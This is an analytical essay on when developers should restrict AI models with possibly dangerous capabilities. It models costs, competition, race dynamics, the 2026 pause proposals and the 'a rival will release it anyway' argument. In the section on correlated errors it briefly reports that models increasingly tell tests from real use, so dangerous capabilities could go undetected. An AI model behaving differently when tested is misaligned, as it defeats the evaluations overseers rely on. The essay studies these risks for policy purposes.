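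A rough estimate of H can still be enough for some decisions, and the formula at least shows which ones. After a positive test in the example, designation is right for society as long as H is above $675 million, so it is still right even if the $20 billion estimate is nearly thirty times too high. After a negative test, it is right only if H is above about $17.3 billion, so a modest error in the estimate, or a modest effort by the company to talk it down, would reverse the decision.

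The problem is worse when most of the expected harm comes from a rare catastrophe. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the averted harm would be $10 billion and a 1% chance that it would be $1 trillion. The average is about $20 billion, as before, but half of it comes from the 1% case. If the chance of catastrophe were really 3%, the average would double and society's threshold would fall to 0.5%. If it were zero, the threshold would rise to 2%. No one could determine from historical records which of these probabilities is right. If the probability of a catastrophe falls too slowly as its size increases, the average is infinite, and the rule would require designating every model with any chance of having the capability. Nobody could follow that rule without some limit on which catastrophes to count.

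Catastrophes also widen the gap between the two thresholds, because a company can't lose more than it has. If H doubles to $40 billion but the developer's loss stays at $400 million, society's threshold falls to 0.5% while the developer's stays at 25%. Uncertainty about how bad a catastrophe could be is a reason for society to be more cautious, but it may hardly affect a developer that already expects to go bankrupt in the worst cases.

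### People who never agreed to the risk

Adding up costs treats a dollar lost by a shareholder and a dollar lost by a hospital patient as equal, though only the shareholder chose the risk. The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette has made this objection to cost-benefit analysis of hazardous technologies. A release can pass the formula's test because it greatly benefits paying customers, while the people who might die from it get nothing.

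Koessler and colleagues note that limits on total risk draw mainly on the principle of utility, and that other principles, such as fairness and human rights, could lead to different limits. Consent is one possible standard, but developers can't get it the way doctors do from each volunteer in a drug trial, because nobody could ask everyone who might be infected if a model helped cause a pandemic. Public consultation is a weak substitute, because a majority can agree to a risk that falls on somebody else.

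A decider can partly meet the objection by giving extra weight to harm that people did not choose. If she counts such harm double, society's threshold in the example falls from 1% to 0.5%. In 2018, Google promised to proceed with materially risky AI applications only where the benefits would "substantially outweigh" the risks. Koessler and colleagues call this risk threshold very vague, but it does lean towards caution.

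A rights-based objection goes further, because extra weight still lets a large enough benefit outweigh anyone's death. But an absolute right not to face any risk from other people's choices would forbid every release, and would also forbid driving. Regulators in other industries have found a compromise. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. This protects individuals from the largest risks, however profitable the activity, and lets regulators weigh costs when a risk falls between the two limits. American oil and gas facilities have to meet stricter limits for places such as schools and hospitals.

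The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell have defended the opposite view, that policy should depend only on people's welfare. The Pareto principle is that society should prefer one policy to another if everyone would be better off under it. "Any Non-Welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle", their 2001 article, argues that anyone who gives fairness weight for its own sake will sometimes have to reject a policy that would benefit everyone.

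That is a serious drawback, but it has limited relevance here, because a release with a real chance of causing mass harm seldom benefits everyone. It matters more before anyone knows who the victims will be. If the same people stand to gain from the model and to suffer from its misuse, a rule that minimises total losses may improve everybody's prospects. But someone in a country where the developer doesn't sell the model gets the risk and almost none of the benefit.

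Designating a model can also harm people who never agreed to the risk, such as a patient whose medicine arrives late because a filter blocked the people designing it. The objection about consent therefore doesn't support designating every doubtful model. It is a reason to consider who loses as well as how much, and to prefer safeguards that leave neither group with a very large loss.

### When delay costs lives

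The example's $200 million designation cost may be far too low if the model could speed up medical research or help defenders find software flaws before criminals do. D should include the loss of those benefits, which can change the decision. Suppose designating the model would lead to 100 deaths that it could have prevented, and the decider values preventing each death at $10 million. D rises by $1 billion to $1.2 billion, and society's threshold rises from 1% to 6%. Society would now clear the model after a negative test, as the developer would.

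The developer's threshold stays at 25% because the developer bears none of the loss from those deaths, so its share of the designation cost falls. Its threshold is now about four times the socially best one instead of 25 times, so a developer that looks reckless when D includes only money may look much less reckless when D includes lives.

This is a good reason to estimate D as carefully as H. It is a weaker reason to reject the rule, since the deaths that a designation prevents count in the same way. The number of deaths a delay causes also depends on what the designation restricts. A delay harms few patients if a fallback model can do most of the medical work or drug researchers get trusted access within days, but it might harm many if the developer withholds the model from everyone for six months. Predictions of lives saved by a new model are at least as uncertain as predictions of attacks,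 and a developer has a commercial interest in predicting many lives saved and few attacks.

### Motives other than profit

The formula so far leaves out any concern that the people who run AI companies may have for strangers' lives. Suppose a developer counts other people's losses at one tenth of its own. In the example, this adds $10 million to its designation cost and $1.96 billion to its loss from a missed capability, so its threshold falls from 25% to 4.7%. Even a weight of one hundredth would lower the threshold from 25% to about 17%.

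If a developer gives even a little weight to other people's losses, its threshold falls sharply, because the outside losses from a missed capability are much larger than anything else in the calculation. This is a strong objection to reading the 25% figure as a prediction. But a developer that gave other people's losses half the weight of its own would have a threshold of 1.5%, which is above the socially best one, and it would still clear the model after a negative test.

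Other motives raise the developer's threshold. Researchers want people to use what they have built, and executives want to be first. Some may believe that their model will do so much good that almost any delay is wrong. That belief has the same effect as greed, but outsiders may find it harder to argue with.

OpenAI's early precautions with Astra and Anthropic's safeguards for models in its "zone of ambiguity" suggest that developers sometimes act on fairly low probabilities. But neither company published the probability it had in mind, and a low threshold can have several causes. The company may care about the victims. It may already have safeguards from an earlier model, so designating another one adds little burden. Or, as in OpenAI's case, a public disaster a few weeks earlier may have made another look much more damaging to the company.

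## How competition changes the threshold

In the running example, designating the model costs the developer $100 million, assuming most customers wait or accept the restricted version. If a rival sells a similar model without restrictions, many of those customers will switch to it.

### Sales that pass to a rival

Suppose the customers who switch take another $200 million of profit with them, so that designation now costs the developer $300 million. Society loses much less, because the rival earns that $200 million. Economists call this business stealing, although the rival has done nothing wrong. Users also lose less than before, since they have a substitute. If the loss to users and everyone else falls from $100 million to $50 million, the example changes as follows:

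| | No rival | With a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's loss from designation | $100 million | $300 million |
| Rival's gain | None | $200 million |
| Loss to users and others | $100 million | $50 million |
| Designation cost to society (D) | $200 million | $150 million |
| Society's threshold | 1% | 0.75% |
| Developer's threshold | 25% | 75% |

Competition raises the developer's threshold and lowers society's, so the developer's goes from 25 times society's to 100 times. These figures assume that the rival's model lacks the dangerous capability, so an attacker gains nothing by switching to it.

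Competition also changes what the developer does after a positive test. In the example, a positive result means a 29.6% chance that the model has the capability. A developer without a rival designates the model at that point, but a developer with a 75% threshold clears it. Even mild competition would be enough, because the developer expects to lose about $118.5 million by clearing the model, and business stealing would only need to add $19 million to the original $100 million cost of designating it.

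A developer that would clear the model regardless of the result has no financial reason to run the test. A test that catches 80% of capable models could wrongly flag only about 1.4% of other models, instead of 10%, for a positive result to justify designation at a 75% threshold.

Competition can also increase a developer's loss from a missed capability, because customers who lose confidence in the developer can switch to a rival. If competition tripled this loss as well, from $400 million to $1.2 billion, the threshold would stay at 25%. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also cautions that competition does not always reduce safety, since liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. But the two losses are unlikely to rise equally, because customers notice a restriction the day it starts but can leave over a missed capability only if someone traces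 an attack to the model.

### Two developers, two different games

Suppose developers A and B have each built a model that tested positive, so each model has about a 30% chance of being dangerous. If both designate, customers have no reason to switch, and each developer loses $100 million. A developer that designates alone loses $300 million, and the other gains $200 million. Clearing a model costs its developer an expected $120 million, which is 30% of $400 million. The table shows the results in millions of dollars, with A's first:

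| | B designates | B clears |
|---|---|---|
| **A designates** | −100, −100 | −300, +80 |
| **A clears** | +80, −300 | −120, −120 |

A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by clearing its model whatever the other does, so both clear their models and lose $120 million each. If both had designated their models, they would have lost only $100 million each.

The game changes if ignoring a warning is much more damaging for a developer that does it alone. When both developers have cleared their models, each can say that it followed industry practice. A lone offender can't say that, and its customers have a more careful company to move to. Suppose a missed capability would cost the lone developer $1.2 billion. Its expected loss is then $360 million, or $160 million after it has counted the profit from its rival's customers:

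| | B designates | B clears |
|---|---|---|
| **A designates** | −100, −100 | −300, −160 |
| **A clears** | −160, −300 | −120, −120 |

Now each developer prefers to designate if the other does, and to clear if the other clears. With these numbers, the dilemma becomes this kind of coordination problem once a missed capability would cost the lone developer more than $1 billion.

In a coordination problem, a promise can be enough, because neither developer wants to break an agreement that it expects the other to keep. But A has to be more than 75% sure that B will designate before it designates its own model, because it loses so much if it does so alone. Outside inspectors or simultaneous announcements could provide that confidence. In the prisoner's dilemma, confidence doesn't help, because a developer that is certain of its rival's caution still gains $180 million by clearing its own model.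 Only a penalty larger than that would change its decision. Someone who mistakes a prisoner's dilemma for a coordination problem will therefore trust pledges too much.

Developers can have reason to keep a pledge even in a prisoner's dilemma if they release models repeatedly. Suppose each developer designates its models as long as the other always has, but clears all its later models once either breaches the agreement. A breach earns $180 million once and costs $20 million at every later release. Keeping the agreement then pays only if a developer values each release at least 90% as much as the one before. A company that expects decades of competition might value later releases that highly, but one that expects the next model to decide the winner would not.

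*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, 2019) argues that AI companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other, gain a lot when everyone cooperates, lose little by cooperating alone, gain little by exploiting a cooperative rival, and lose a lot when nobody cooperates. All of these except trust correspond to numbers in the tables, and a policy could change any of them. For example, if trusted access kept enough customers to bring the cost of designating alone below $120 million, A would designate in the first game whatever B did.

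### What models of AI races add

The best-known formal model is *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, first circulated in 2013. Several teams race to build a powerful AI system, and each chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The danger can grow with the number of teams and with their enmity, meaning how much each minds another team winning. More surprisingly, it can also grow when teams know more about one another's capabilities. This complicates the case for publishing test results, although disclosing a model's capabilities is different from disclosing the precautions around it.

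Shared danger may not be enough to make competitors careful. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe that would hit every competitor doesn't affect when each one moves, because it cancels out of the calculation. Intuitively, a company that expects its rival to go ahead can't escape the catastrophe by holding back. This reasoning fails if the company's own restraint would make the catastrophe less likely.

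Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers three companies that each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Going faster improves a company's chance of a commercial prize but adds to a danger that all three share. In the baseline, the racing companies get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1% chance. Removing the contest for the prize would close more than 90% of the gap between those two probabilities, even if each company still ignored the danger it imposed on the others. If the chance of catastrophe from racing is 25% instead, removing the contest would close 69% of the gap. The contest's share is smaller if the calculation removes the shared danger first.

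The size of that effect depends a lot on how Gan built the model. Gan assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on research, then adjusted the strength of the contest until the companies in the model would choose to spend that much. Their other motives explain only a small part of the speed of research, so the contest has to explain the rest. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not measurements. Gan's model also concerns loss of control over AI and the speed of research, not the decision to designate a finished AI model.

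In Gan's model, one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. But the common rule maximises the companies' joint payoff and leaves out losses to everyone else. Likewise, in the running example, an agreement that stopped developers from taking each other's customers would lower the threshold from 75% to 25%, its level without a rival, but not to 1%, because victims outside the industry would still bear 98% of the harm from a missed capability.

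Experiments suggest that companies are most likely to take risks when they are behind. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a race in which a player can either pay to advance one safe step or advance one and a half unsafe ones. Unsafe steps always earn more in the current round but raise the player's own chance of a later setback. In an idealised race between people, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players responded to their opponent's earlier choices and chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind. If companies behave similarly, a developer trying to catch up will be the most tempted to dismiss a positive test. Companies may differ from experimental subjects, though, and an AI developer has less reason to hold back than the players did because most of the risk falls on other people.

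### When one mistake is enough

Having more developers increases the risk that a dangerous capability gets out, even without competition. Suppose five developers each have a model with the same dangerous capability, and each independently has a 10% chance of missing it. The chance that all five find it is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one misses it is 41%. With ten developers, it would be 65%. An attacker needs only one model, so one developer's miss is enough to let the capability out.

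Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse. It can arise even among people who all want what is best for everyone, if each can act alone and they judge the situation differently. Fines for selfish behaviour would therefore not remove it. Business stealing makes it worse, because customers of the four cautious developers move to the one that made the mistake.

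Different developers' errors are probably correlated. METR found that their safety policies share the same basic components. Similar tests may fail in similar ways. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Models that behave differently when tested could mislead several companies at once.

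If the five developers' errors were perfectly correlated instead of independent, the chance that at least one missed the capability, and so could release a dangerous model, would fall from 41% to 10%. But the chance that all five missed it, leaving none to warn of the danger, would rise from one in 100,000 to 10%. The average number of misses per capability would be 0.5 in both cases.

Independent testers can benefit from their disagreements if they share results. If the five models are similar and the developers all follow the majority, they miss the capability only when at least three of the five tests miss it, which happens about 0.9% of the time. Requiring every developer to designate as soon as one does would miss even fewer capabilities but produce many false positives. If each test wrongly flagged 10% of harmless models, at least one of five tests would raise a false alarm 41% of the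 time.

### Attempts to slow down together

Leading developers spent much of autumn 2026 asking for common limits. On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules and for governments to set shared safety bars for when development should slow or stop. It wanted these requirements to apply to itself and its competitors (The Next Web, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Two days later, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies.

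AI company employees also published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei linked to it in his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which proposed three steps. First, each leading developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

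Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) quotes Altman replying that OpenAI would accept evaluators on the same terms, and Elon Musk replying that Amodei was right. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Evaluators are relatively cheap, and a company loses few customers by admitting them, so a rival's example may be enough to make others follow. Slowing down costs much more, and neither man named in his reply a model or training run that his company would delay.

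In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a more specific limit based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, where lower scores are better. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, GPT-4 scored about 0.91 on the logarithmic scale OpenAI uses, and major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be. Under his proposal, developers would commit not to go below an agreed score until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough, which would set a "cannot rule out" standard for the whole industry.

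International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) noted that the proposal did not specify the monitoring milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure of progress, but describes it as essentially a measure of pretraining. According to Bengio and colleagues, improvements increasingly come from work done after pretraining, so a company could stay within the limit and still build a much more dangerous model. Companies would also have to measure perplexity on the same text for their scores to be comparable.

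On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, offered the company's *People must remain in control of the future* as a starting point for shared safety standards. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but they also credit competition with driving progress and preventing concentrated power. Amodei had published a sequel to his essay a few hours earlier. By then, both companies were asking for limits that would bind everyone. Such limits would solve the prisoner's dilemma if someone enforced them.

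### Objections to joint limits

Antitrust law normally forbids competitors from agreeing to delay their products. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes the plan as including an antitrust waiver. The restriction is reasonable because two developers allowed to decide jointly which models are too dangerous to sell could also withhold harmless ones and charge more for their existing products. An agreement to share test results and use the same capability thresholds is less open to this abuse than one about release dates, because each company still decides when to finish its model and what to charge.

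The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that pacing would shut out newcomers, the same charge Le Pogam made against regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to the industry setting its own pace and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. Amodei's first essay gives this objection some support by promising that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice developers' commercial advantage, since a slowdown that preserves everyone's position benefits the leader most. Support from a company that is behind would be stronger evidence that a proposal isn't self-serving, because that company would be giving up a chance to catch up.

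An agreement that leaves out newcomers doesn't end business stealing, because a newcomer that doesn't restrict its models takes customers from the leading companies that do. The agreement can avoid this by covering any model above a certain capability, whoever built it, and exempting weaker ones.

The pace of AI research is hard to verify from outside, because a data centre training a new model looks the same as one answering users' questions. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance, according to The New Indian Express. Designations are easier to check than the pace of research, because customers notice when a company restricts a model. But customers can't see a positive test result that the company explained away, which is why evaluators with access to internal records matter. Gan cites a related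 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two companies to sustain a slower pace.

International competition raises the same problems without a common government to enforce a solution. The New Indian Express summarises a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute with four cases: both players pause, both race, both prefer to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader pauses while the follower sprints to overtake it. The article puts Amodei's view of China in the last case, and reports that in the model the sprint ends when the follower comes to see catastrophe as worse, not when its supply of chips falls. If so, sharing evidence of danger with China may matter more than Amodei's emphasis on export controls suggests, though one simplified model is a weak basis for chip policy.

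International competition matters more the longer a designation delays a model. According to WPXI, Amodei estimates that American companies are no more than a few months apart and that their models are six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. For short delays, domestic competition is therefore the bigger obstacle. A year's delay would use up the entire lead over China.

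### Whether the 2026 pauses show that caution can survive competition

OpenAI and Anthropic paused training and restricted models in 2026 without an agreement that bound their rivals, which shows that unilateral caution is possible despite competition. OpenAI also tightened controls on Astra when it had only preliminary evidence. A company with a 75% threshold would not have done that for financial reasons alone.

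Developers had more reason than usual to be cautious that year. The Hugging Face break-in had just shown how a failure could damage a developer's reputation. If a missed capability would cost the developer in the running example $4 billion instead of $400 million, its threshold would be 7.5% even with business stealing. OpenAI was also short of computing power. Siddiqui reports that in September the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan so it could serve existing ones. A company already turning customers away loses fewer sales when it restricts a model.

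The pauses were also limited. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during its six-week delay, which would recover some of the lost time. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, so outsiders cannot verify the delay, and that the company's products kept arriving on time. But it also quotes Amodei as saying that holding back Mythos from February to June probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If that is accurate, Anthropic gave up more by holding back Mythos than by delaying for six weeks.

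Delays may set developers back further as progress speeds up. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reports. At that rate, a six-week delay forgoes about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have the year before.

Competition may sometimes reward caution. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". When one of Anthropic's responsible practices attracts a new employee, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which pushes others to race too. He adds that job candidates may praise a practice because they want to be hired.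 Recruitment probably spreads cheap precautions, such as publishing a risk report, but it is less likely to persuade a company to give up $300 million in sales.

Outsiders also see the models that companies held back but not the positive tests they dismissed, so the pauses can't show how often competition prevents caution. Better evidence would come from a company that was behind, had no recent scandal, and withheld a finished model while its rival sold one. OpenAI came closest when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. But the Hugging Face break-in had happened only two months earlier, and the model's misbehaviour could have caused OpenAI another public failure.

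## The argument that a rival will release it anyway

Suppose a developer finds a dangerous hacking ability in its new model, but a rival already sells a model that can do the same. The developer's executives might reason like this:

1. A rival has released this capability, or soon will.
2. If we restrict our model, attackers will use the rival's, so we will prevent very little harm.
3. Restricting our model will cost us sales and some of our influence over the industry.
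4. We should therefore not restrict it.

The second step concerns the victims, so the argument is more than a worry about losing customers, and even a company that cared only about the victims could accept it. A release's marginal risk is the harm it adds to what would have happened without it. Displacement is the harm that would have happened anyway through a rival's model.

### How the argument entered safety frameworks

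OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company lower its required safeguards if a rival releases a model with a High or Critical capability and weaker protection. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this, judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI published it.

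The first condition may be the hardest to meet. In November 2026, OpenAI admitted that it was increasingly making major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs had comparable standards. The last condition is hard for outsiders to check. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't say how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

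OpenAI can also take rivals into account without meeting the four conditions. When its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of leaders, judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, one factor is the risk that other companies' models already pose. A careless rival could therefore influence an ordinary release decision without any public announcement.

On 18 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework. When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical two weeks later, it still linked to its April 2025 announcement of the existing version.

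In the 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind wrote that some safeguards protect society only if all the relevant companies adopt them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether other companies did. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, takes a similar view of pauses. An interviewer asked him whether he would advocate a pause if every other company and country paused too, and he answered, "I think so," according to the transcript in Shapira's *Special Report*.

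Meta went further in 2025 by building the comparison into its capability threshold. A model reached the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic threat scenario, so a model that merely matched what attackers already had might not qualify.

The EU's Code of Practice, which AI companies can sign to help show that they comply with EU law, is stricter about which models a company may cite. A company can skip some assessment work if its model is at least as safe as a reference model. But the company must know enough about the reference model to make the comparison, and that model's own risks must be acceptable, so a reckless rival's model would not qualify.

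### The pause pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. In March 2025, Anthropic still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

Version 3.0, in February 2026, ended that unconditional commitment. Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company kept this explanation in version 3.4, which took effect in July, but added that the situation "has not yet arisen", so the change was based on a forecast.

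Not everything in the policy depends on rivals. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do whatever others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its filters for biological and chemical weapons are in the first group, and it promises to maintain or improve them. It has also promised to delay very advanced models, which are roughly those that could automate AI research, in two situations:

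- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe.
- Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, has strong safety measures. Anthropic will then delay until its own are at least as good.

Neither promise covers Anthropic's original worry, a careless competitor close behind. In that case, the company says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

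Anthropic has made the argument somewhat harder for itself to use. If it decides that the industry's models pose a high risk and cites its rivals to justify going ahead, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs. It must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Two executives can usually approve the risk report alone, but if the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve it.

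In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz treats the change as a matter of trust and asks whether Anthropic broke its promises. If a company makes a pledge partly to encourage others, withdrawing it under competitive pressure removes much of that encouragement, because rivals will expect the company to withdraw its next pledge too.

However, GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic saw a perverse incentive in the old pledge. Reaching a higher capability threshold would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare that a model had reached it. Dropping the pledge may therefore make missed capabilities less likely, because a company that can acknowledge a capability without having to pause has less reason to explain away a positive test.

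Nine months later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, though no pledge clearly required it to, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Companies can evidently hold back models voluntarily, but outsiders can't base plans on a decision the company is free to reverse.

### Whether the rival's model is a real substitute

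A rival's release cancels the benefit of withholding a model only if attackers can use the rival's model for the same purpose. Two models with similar overall scores may differ greatly in their ability to find software flaws. The rival may also vet its users, filter their requests and close suspicious accounts. An open-weight model is a better substitute in this respect, because anyone who has downloaded it can remove its safeguards and run it unobserved. But the attacker still needs suitable computers and some technical skill, which the novices in many threat models don't have.

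A company that claims a lead of several months also admits that no rival offers the same capability yet. Amodei said Anthropic gave up part of such a lead by holding back Mythos, which implies that attackers had no equally good alternative for at least some of that time.

If a rival has not yet released its model, the developer's own decision can influence whether it does. A leading model shows competitors what is possible and gives them a reason to hurry. They may also train their models on its answers. Amodei accepts that being ahead accelerates the field. A developer that releases early and then points to a rival's similar model may have helped bring about that model.

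Even when the substitute is good, a second supplier usually adds some harm. If an attacker has an independent 10% chance of getting past each company's safeguards, having two models to try raises his chance of getting past at least one to 19%. Competition may also lower the price he pays. And if the first company withdraws its model after an attack, the second model is still on sale. This last point doesn't apply when the first model is open-weight, since nobody can recall the copies.

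### What displacement does to the thresholds

In the running example, designating the model costs society $200 million and prevents $20 billion of harm if the capability is present, so society's threshold is 1%. If 90% of that harm would happen anyway through a rival's model, designation prevents only $2 billion and the threshold rises to 10%.

| Share of the harm that would happen anyway | Harm that designation prevents | Society's threshold |
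|---|---|---|
| 0% | $20 billion | 1% |
| 50% | $10 billion | 2% |
| 90% | $2 billion | 10% |
| 95% | $1 billion | 20% |
| 99% | $200 million | 100% |

If 90% of the harm would happen anyway, society would clear a model with a 5% chance of having the capability, though it would otherwise designate that model. After the positive test in the example, which leaves a 29.6% chance that the capability is present, society would still designate the model. That decision would reverse only if more than about 96.6% of the harm would happen anyway.

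Small errors in estimating displacement matter most near the bottom of the table. Raising the estimate from 90% to 99% moves the threshold from 10% to a level no model can exceed, and nobody can estimate displacement that precisely. A developer that wants to release has an obvious reason to prefer the higher estimate. It also knows little about its rivals' private tests and unpublished safeguards, so it could easily arrive at that estimate in good faith.

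The developer's own threshold stays at 25%. It still loses $400 million if an attacker uses its model, because customers and investigators will ask which model he used, regardless of what else was available. With 90% displacement, society's threshold rises from 1% to 10%, so the developer's threshold is 2.5 times society's instead of 25 times. At probabilities between 1% and 10%, clearing the model is now right for society as well as profitable for the developer. Between 10% and 25%, it is profitable but still wrong for society.

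In the earlier example with a competitor, designation cost society only $150 million. With 90% displacement, society's threshold is then 7.5% rather than 10%, while business stealing keeps the developer's at 75%. If the rival's model could also replace 90% of what society loses through designation, the designation cost would fall by the same proportion as the averted harm, and society's threshold would return to 1%. A developer that assumes attackers can use the rival's model instead should therefore assume that doctors and programmers can too.

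### The months before a rival catches up

If no rival has the capability yet, a restriction can at least delay the harm. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. In January 2026, it estimated that Chinese models, which include many of the leading open-weight ones, lagged by an average of seven months. That is within Amodei's range of six to twelve months. These estimates concern general ability, so the lag in biology or hacking could be longer or shorter.

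Suppose, for illustration, that the $20 billion of harm would be spread evenly over the two years after release, and that an equally capable, unguarded model would displace all of it from the day it appeared. The developer could keep its restriction for the full two years or lift it when the rival caught up. If half of the $200 million designation cost comes at the start and the rest accumulates evenly, the thresholds are as follows:

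| Rival's lag | Harm prevented in that time | Society's threshold if the restriction lasts two years | Society's threshold if it ends when the rival catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $2.5 billion | 8% | 4.5% |
| 7 months | $5.8 billion | 3.4% | 2.2% |
| 12 months | $10 billion | 2% | 1.5% |

Society should designate a model with a 29.6% chance of being dangerous even if a rival's release is only three months behind, though such a short lag is a good reason to keep the restriction short.

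Defenders can make the delay more valuable by repairing software. If three months of repairs, like those under Project Glasswing, reduced the later harm by 10%, they would prevent another $1.75 billion in harm, and the 8% threshold in the table would fall to 4.7%. But if attackers needed a year to learn how to use a new capability, little harm would occur in the first three months, and a restriction that ended then would prevent less harm than the table shows.

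### Acts that seem to make no difference

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit accepted part of the excuse that someone else would have done it. In one of his examples, four people are needed to rescue a hundred trapped miners. You could be one of the four, but if you go elsewhere, someone else will take your place, and you can save ten other people on your own. Parfit thought you should save the ten, since the miners will live either way. By the same reasoning, a developer should care whether its restraint would prevent anything.

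In another of Parfit's examples, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If that were a good excuse, nobody would have wronged him. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it makes no difference by itself.

Two developers can each argue that the other will release its model anyway. Suppose there is a 5% chance that both of their models have the capability, and otherwise neither does. If the capability is present, releasing both models causes $20 billion of harm and releasing one causes $18 billion. Designating each model costs society $200 million. A developer that designates alone prevents an expected $100 million of harm, which is less than the $200 million cost. If both designate, they prevent an expected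 $1 billion of harm at a cost of $400 million.

Two developers that care only about society could therefore each correctly conclude that acting alone isn't worthwhile, and leave society $600 million worse off than if they had acted together. But each would designate if it expected the other to, because it would then prevent the remaining $18 billion. This makes an agreement easier to reach than in a prisoner's dilemma between selfish developers. The natural response for a company that sincerely believes the second step of the argument is to promise its rival, before deciding to release, that it will designate if the rival does.

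Parfit's example of the shooters is less helpful when a rival has already published an open-weight model. The two developers can no longer agree to withhold the capability, so the second has to estimate how much harm another supplier would add, which may be very little.

### A baseline that moves

Jonathan Glover examined a related problem in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch, a plate of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, but they all go hungry again. Glover thought it absurd to conclude that none of the bandits had done any harm, and argued that each is responsible for a fraction of the harm.

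Developers can repeat the bandits' mistake if their safety frameworks let them measure each release's added risk against a baseline that includes earlier releases. Suppose they accept any model that adds no more than 10% to the existing risk. Ten releases that each added the full 10% would raise the risk to about 2.6 times its original level, even though every developer had followed the rule.

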